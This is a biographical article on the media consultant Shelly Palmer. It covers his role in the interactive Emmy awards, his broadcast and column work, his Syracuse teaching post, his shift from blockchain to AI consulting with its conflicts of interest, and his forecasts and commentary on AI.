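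The academy had its own reasons for wanting the awards. Price told Next TV that many of its new members were under 30 and worked in digital media, and that the awards gave such people a reason to join. Charlie Jablonski, who headed the technical awards committee, said the academy was "late probably in recognizing" the change. Next TV's report does not mention Palmer, and the national awards committee formally approved the awards. Palmer can fairly claim to have helped create them, but the evidence does not show that he did so alone.

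TV Tech's *Asset management pioneers get Emmy nominations* lists ABC Enhanced Television among the first nominees, for its interactive platform. This was awkward, since Disney had hired Palmer as a consultant for such work two years earlier. At the ceremony in New York that October, ABC lost to Cablevision's interactive cable service, and NASCAR.com's PitCommand won the award for enhancing a programme, according to TV Tech's *2003 Tech Emmys Awarded*.

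Others extended the idea. In *Daytime Emmys*, Maloney (2006) traced a separate award for original video made for computers and phones to the news producer Av Westin. Westin had watched people send pictures of the December 2004 tsunami from their phones and concluded that such work deserved an Emmy.

Palmer's awards were held at CES only for a time, though they are sometimes described as an annual event there. TV Tech's *National Academy of Television announces broadcast tech Emmy Award winners* reported that the academy presented its technology Emmys at CES in January 2007, with three further advanced media categories. The ceremony later moved to trade shows run by the broadcasters' association. fxguide's *Congrats to the Engineering, Science & Technology Emmy Award Winners* gives a Los Angeles venue for 2026, when NATAS and the separate Television Academy honoured technology jointly.

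Sources conflict on whether Palmer himself has won an Emmy. In 2012 the video production page of his website called him an Emmy winner for *Celebrity Mole Yucatán*. The WICT biography of about 2010, six years after the award, describes him only as "Twice Emmy® Award-nominated". The Television Academy's *Celebrity Mole* page, the official record of the 2004 award for interactive programming, credits Rick Mandler, Jason R. Grant, Richard Cardran, David Jensen and Michael Petrusis. Unless NATAS gave the programme a second award, Palmer is not one of its credited winners.

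### Programmes, commentary and columns

From the mid-2000s Palmer hosted several technology programmes, most of them with his name in the title. Few biographies and announcements record when a programme began or ended, so the table gives the dates at which they place him in each role.

| Programme | Palmer's role | Documented |
|---|---|---|
| *HotPop*, teen music and lifestyle show on the cable channel WAM! | Creator and executive producer | Before 2010 |
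| *Media 3.0 with Shelly Palmer*, television | Host | 2007 |
| *MediaBytes*, daily online news | Producer and host | 2010 |
| *Digital Life with Shelly Palmer*, weekly television | Host | 2010 |
| *Shelly Palmer Digital Living*, monthly Fox television | Host | About 2013 |
| *Shelly Palmer Digital Living Daily*, syndicated radio | Host | About 2013 and 2014 |
| *Techstream*, podcast | Co-host with Seth Everett | 2021 or later |
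| *#CryptoWednesday*, livestream | Host | 2021 or later |

The half-hour programme *Digital Life* ran on Tuesdays at 10 p.m. on NY Nonstop, the secondary digital channel of WNBC, NBC's New York station, according to the WICT biography. NAB placed it on WNBC itself, which suggests a larger platform than it had. United Stations syndicated the radio report to local stations, but the biographies do not give the number of stations that carried it.

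Palmer's work for Fox 5, the Fox station in New York, has lasted longer. He was its on-air technology expert by about 2013, and according to his Newhouse School profile he covers technology and business for its morning show, *Good Day New York*. The profile also describes him as a regular commentator on CNN and CNBC. On all three channels he comments on programmes that other people produce. In 2010 his role at CNN was with its website. The profile is undated and written in the present tense, so it is weak evidence for which of these appearances continue.

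By 2010 Palmer also had weekly columns in the *Jack Myers Media Business Report*, a trade publication, and *The Huffington Post*. In September 2019 the advertising trade magazine Adweek (2019) announced his weekly column "Think About This…". Palmer said he wanted to provoke conversation about deepfakes, bias in AI, social media addiction and data privacy. By then he was writing less about the future of television and more about the effects of technology in general.

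Adweek introduced him as one of LinkedIn's "Top Voices in Technology", a list of members whose posts the site chose to highlight. The Paley Center had called him one of the top ten. MMA Global and the Newhouse School call him LinkedIn's "Top Voice in Technology" in their biographies, though he was one of several people on the list.

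## Teaching at Syracuse and commentary on AI, 2021 to 2026

On 6 October 2021 Syracuse University announced that Palmer was joining the Newhouse School as Professor of Advanced Media in Residence. The university's news service described his duties in *Media and Tech Thought Leader Joins Newhouse as Professor of Advanced Media* (Loughlin, 2021). In the autumn he would teach New Media Business remotely to master's students in new media management, and visit campus to work with them and give a public lecture. In the spring he would teach Case Studies in New Media with Adam Peruta, the programme's director, and help with the course's four days in New York City, when students tour media companies, meet alumni and pitch projects to professionals. Mark Lodato, the dean, planned to seek his advice on the master's curriculum, new certificate programmes and research related to the industry.

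Universities grant tenure, a permanent post, after other scholars review several years of a professor's research and teaching. They can then dismiss the professor only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. They usually offer "in residence" posts for a fixed, renewable term to people with careers elsewhere, and choose them more for professional experience than for published research. Some universities also give the title to full-time academics. Palmer's post looks like the usual kind, since he remained chief executive of The Palmer Group, taught his first course remotely and co-taught the second.

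The Newhouse School still listed Palmer in May 2026, but his profile names no courses and it is unclear what he teaches now. The programme he joined has since become advanced media management. The school assigned the programme's course AI for Media Professionals to Michael Clarke, a new professor of practice, along with a course on content management and the final project.

### The talk on adaptability

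Palmer gave a talk at the school on 16 November, probably in 2021, when the university had promised a public lecture. According to its title, everything students were learning about the field would "soon be irrelevant", and the talk would offer a remedy. *Newhouse professor says adaptability is key in communications*, a report for the school by Kurkjy, a student, does not mention AI, which also suggests that the talk took place before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022.

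That remedy was to "test and learn on a daily basis". He said new tools kept appearing in every part of the business, from journalism to public relations, each giving an opening to whoever learned it first. He therefore advised students to focus less on the details of any one technology than on how to think about the next. "You don't have to be Tarantino," he told them, arguing that every company is now a media company by default and needs storytellers, so demand for people with these skills reaches far beyond broadcasters and publishers.

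The title overstates the argument, because if students can learn a way of thinking about new tools, at least that part of their education will last. Palmer made a similar point in 2017, when he told strategy+business about a cave painting in El Castillo, Spain, that is more than 40,000 years old. He said the artist made it to be seen, and that people still make television commercials for the same reason. He added that having something to say and getting it across had not changed, and probably never would.

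### AI as a business

Palmer's main subject has changed several times. In 2017 his email newsletter focused especially on smart cars and smart homes, according to strategy+business. When he joined Syracuse, the Newhouse School listed The Palmer Group's work as digital transformation, data science, marketing, strategy, "hybrid workforce solutions" and blockchain. The school gave the most detail on blockchain, the subject of his book that year, including cryptocurrency and NFTs (digital tokens that record who owns something). The list did not name AI, although the firm had emphasised machine learning in 2018.

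NFT prices collapsed in 2022, and ChatGPT arrived that November. By September 2024, the mobile marketing company AppsFlyer was introducing Palmer on its podcast as an "AI Thought Leader" and a leading adviser on AI transformation. The episode, *AI or Die* (2024), covered AI agents, which carry out tasks through software with little step-by-step instruction. The host's summary presents AI as a permanent shift in how businesses create value. Consultants on new technology have to change subjects as the technology changes, so Palmer's move from blockchain to AI doesn't count against him, but he has a commercial reason to present each new subject as urgent.

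Palmer's daily newsletter is his most direct route to possible clients. In 2021, Loughlin wrote that it had more than 600,000 subscribers. That figure probably came from Palmer, since it appears in a paragraph of credentials much like those in his official biography. Many people never open the newsletters they receive, but if one subscriber in ten read this one, a consultant with a small permanent staff would still be reaching 60,000 people a day.

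He also offers a free online course, *Generative AI for Execs*, about systems that produce text, images and other material on request. In what was apparently his Black Friday newsletter of 2023, he joked that the course was "100% off" and still free. In the same newsletter, he pointed readers to his guide to 16 "prompt frameworks", templates for writing instructions to ChatGPT. A free course can bring in business by introducing a consultant to executives who later hire the firm.

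One objection to Palmer's commentary is that he sells advice on the technology he reviews. The newsletter that promoted the course also told readers not to panic about AI. An executive who had decided that AI was too dangerous or not worth the trouble would have little reason to take the course or hire The Palmer Group. This doesn't make Palmer's opinions wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to those that could lose him business.

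### The 1-800-Flowers.com board

On 24 April 2025, the board of 1-800-Flowers.com, an online seller of flowers and gifts, appointed Palmer a director and a member of its Technology & Cybersecurity Committee. The company reported this the next day in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission after certain events. Like the other outside directors, he receives $50,000 a year in cash and $100,000 a year in restricted stock, which he cannot sell straight away. The company reduced both amounts for the first year because he joined partway through.

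The company also said that it had no transactions with Palmer that securities rules required it to disclose. Those rules cover dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director has a material interest, so the company would have had to disclose a large consulting contract with The Palmer Group, but not a smaller one.

His first term ran until the annual meeting, which the company's *Proxy Statement* (2025) set for 10 December 2025, and he needed the shareholders' votes to stay on.

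### The 2017 forecast

Palmer had views on AI well before it became his main business. In the strategy+business interview, he sorted work by whether it is manual or cognitive and by whether it is predictable. An assembly line worker does mostly predictable manual work, which a company can automate if the cost makes sense. The chief executive of a multinational does mostly unpredictable cognitive work, the hardest kind to automate. Palmer thought machine learning had just become able to do the easier kinds of unpredictable cognitive work, such as driving, and he expected "a big shakeup" in trucking and taxis.

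He then listed the white-collar jobs that machines would take first, including those of middle managers, accountants, report writers, radiologists, graphic artists and composers of background music. Preschool and elementary teachers, judges, politicians, professional athletes and mental health professionals would be among the last, along with a very few truly original artists. Palmer ranked jobs partly by whether doing them well "requires humanity", and put those that did last. Predictability alone would not explain his ranking, since a radiologist's cases vary a great deal.

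Palmer said that most human creativity is average, and that a machine can match the average without being Mozart. He believed AI could easily produce much of the background music he used to write, and that it would satisfy enough clients, though not all, "to put a huge dent in the business". In his view, basic factual writing and marketing copy were just as exposed. The questions children learn to answer at school (who, what, when, where, why and how) are already an algorithm, he argued, and marketers follow a similar process when they check each piece against a list of qualities the brand wants and rewrite it until it passes, so that 3,000 marketers can sound like one company.

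Palmer expected AI to lead to layoffs, and did not accept that its main effect would be to make the same staff more productive. He imagined a machine that could design a gala invitation, with a Chagall-style picture and lettering to suit the brand. He argued that a department with ten art directors would then lay off at least two, and that more layoffs would follow because every chief executive knows that competitors are cutting the same costs.

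The interviewer asked how a future Billy Joel or Elton John would get the experience to become great if machines did the ordinary work. Palmer replied that neither could emerge today anyway, because record labels no longer gave artists years to develop. His reply explains why the problem is older than AI but offers no solution. He said AI "completely devastates the middle of the business", which is where he learned to write music.

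Much of the forecast has held up. By 2024 anyone could type a description into a program such as Suno and get back a finished song, and chatbots were writing passable marketing copy. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities by 2025. But the forecast has not held up for radiology, where American hospitals were still short of staff in 2025. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had taken a similar view to Palmer's, saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

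The forecast is hard to reconcile with what he later told the Newhouse students. In 2017 he predicted that rare creative geniuses would be safe and journeymen would be in trouble, but at Syracuse he reassured journeymen that they did not have to be Tarantino. Both could be true if companies need far more storytelling than before and still want people to direct the machines that produce it. Palmer's art department doesn't fit that explanation, since the work there stays the same while the jobs disappear.

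### "At least not yet"

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. News reports then said that some of the company's researchers considered an internal project called Q* a possible danger to humanity. In *AI and the end of humanity*, Palmer tried to calm his readers. He was "pretty sure" that Q* combined two known techniques. One was A*, a method of finding the shortest route between two points, and the other was presumably Q-learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take. He concluded that AI was not an existential threat, "at least not yet".

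His guess about Q* was reasonable, but it has little support. Reuters later linked the project to the reasoning models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024. OpenAI trained those models partly by reward, as in Q-learning, but has not described using A*. The guess was also a weak basis for reassurance, because a system's familiar parts do not show how capable it will be, and "not yet" leaves open when the answer might change.

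Palmer has also argued that fear of a distant catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The law firm Reed Smith summarised one of his articles in an undated note, *Real fears*. It lists the manipulation of people's choices and of financial markets, deepfakes, hacking, cyber warfare and the loss of privacy. These problems were already affecting people while technology leaders and the press talked about a dystopian future. The argument assumes that attention is scarce, so a regulator or executive who worries about one danger neglects the other. If they can attend to both, the present harms are no reason to dismiss the later ones. Some measures, such as better computer security, would help with both.

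Palmer sounded less sure in *The Truth About AI in Marketing with Shelly Palmer*, a Marketing Architects podcast from 2024 or later. He said that AI was so far doing "the simple stuff", by training on other people's work, and that "nobody knows what's going to happen" with the systems that were learning to reason.

### Amplifying skill

In his clearest criticism of an AI product, Palmer objected to a Google advertisement's suggestion that people should use AI to express their innermost thoughts and feelings. The advertisement was almost certainly "Dear Sydney", a commercial shown during the 2024 Olympics, in which a father asks Google's Gemini to help write his daughter's fan letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone. Google took it off the Olympic broadcasts after widespread criticism.

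Palmer's article carried a notice that he had used AI in producing it. In *Enriching generative AI with proprietary data*, he answered a query about the apparent contradiction by confirming that the notice was accurate. He said he uses AI for preliminary research, proofreading and images, as a thesaurus and grammar checker, and for anything else it will do faster than his other tools, but would never ask it to write something and call the result his own.

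He then gave his general view that generative AI is "a skills amplifier, not a skills democratizer". Because he knows his subject, he knows which parts of the work to speed up. Someone without that knowledge can get an equally fluent page from the same system but cannot easily tell whether it is good.

Research on this is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped novices most and did little for the most experienced, which looks much more like democratizing. But the assistant was trained on conversations from the company's best agents, and the problems were fairly routine. Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with small business owners in Kenya and found that AI advice helped those already doing well and hurt those who were struggling. Palmer's claim seems to fit routine work less well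 than open-ended work, where users have to choose what to ask and which answers to trust.

The episode also helps in judging Palmer's conflict of interest. He publicly attacked one of the largest AI companies, but he risked little by doing so, because his business depends on companies adopting AI in general, not on whether anyone likes Gemini. He also told readers how he used AI to write an article, but that does not show who pays his firm. Advising executives to leave AI out of some profitable part of their business would be better evidence of independence.

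### The columns of late 2026

Palmer returned to the value of human skill in "Sand Gods and Meat Proxies", a late 2026 column that argued that people remain responsible for what AI does and that judgment becomes scarce. This is close to his earlier point about amplification. If a machine can supply any number of competent drafts or plans, a person who can tell a good one from a bad one is worth more. The message is more hopeful for experienced staff than for beginners, who have traditionally learned judgment by doing the routine work that Palmer expected machines to take.

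Two other columns from the same period have much more alarming titles, "Your AI Apocalypse Playbook" and "Your Personal AI Emergency Playbook". Their tone is far from the 2023 advice to stay calm, although a playbook is a plan for coping and does not commit him to a forecast of disaster. In November 2026 he was also urging executives to use AI assistants. Preparing for an emergency is compatible with adopting the technology, and a company might hire The Palmer Group to help with either.
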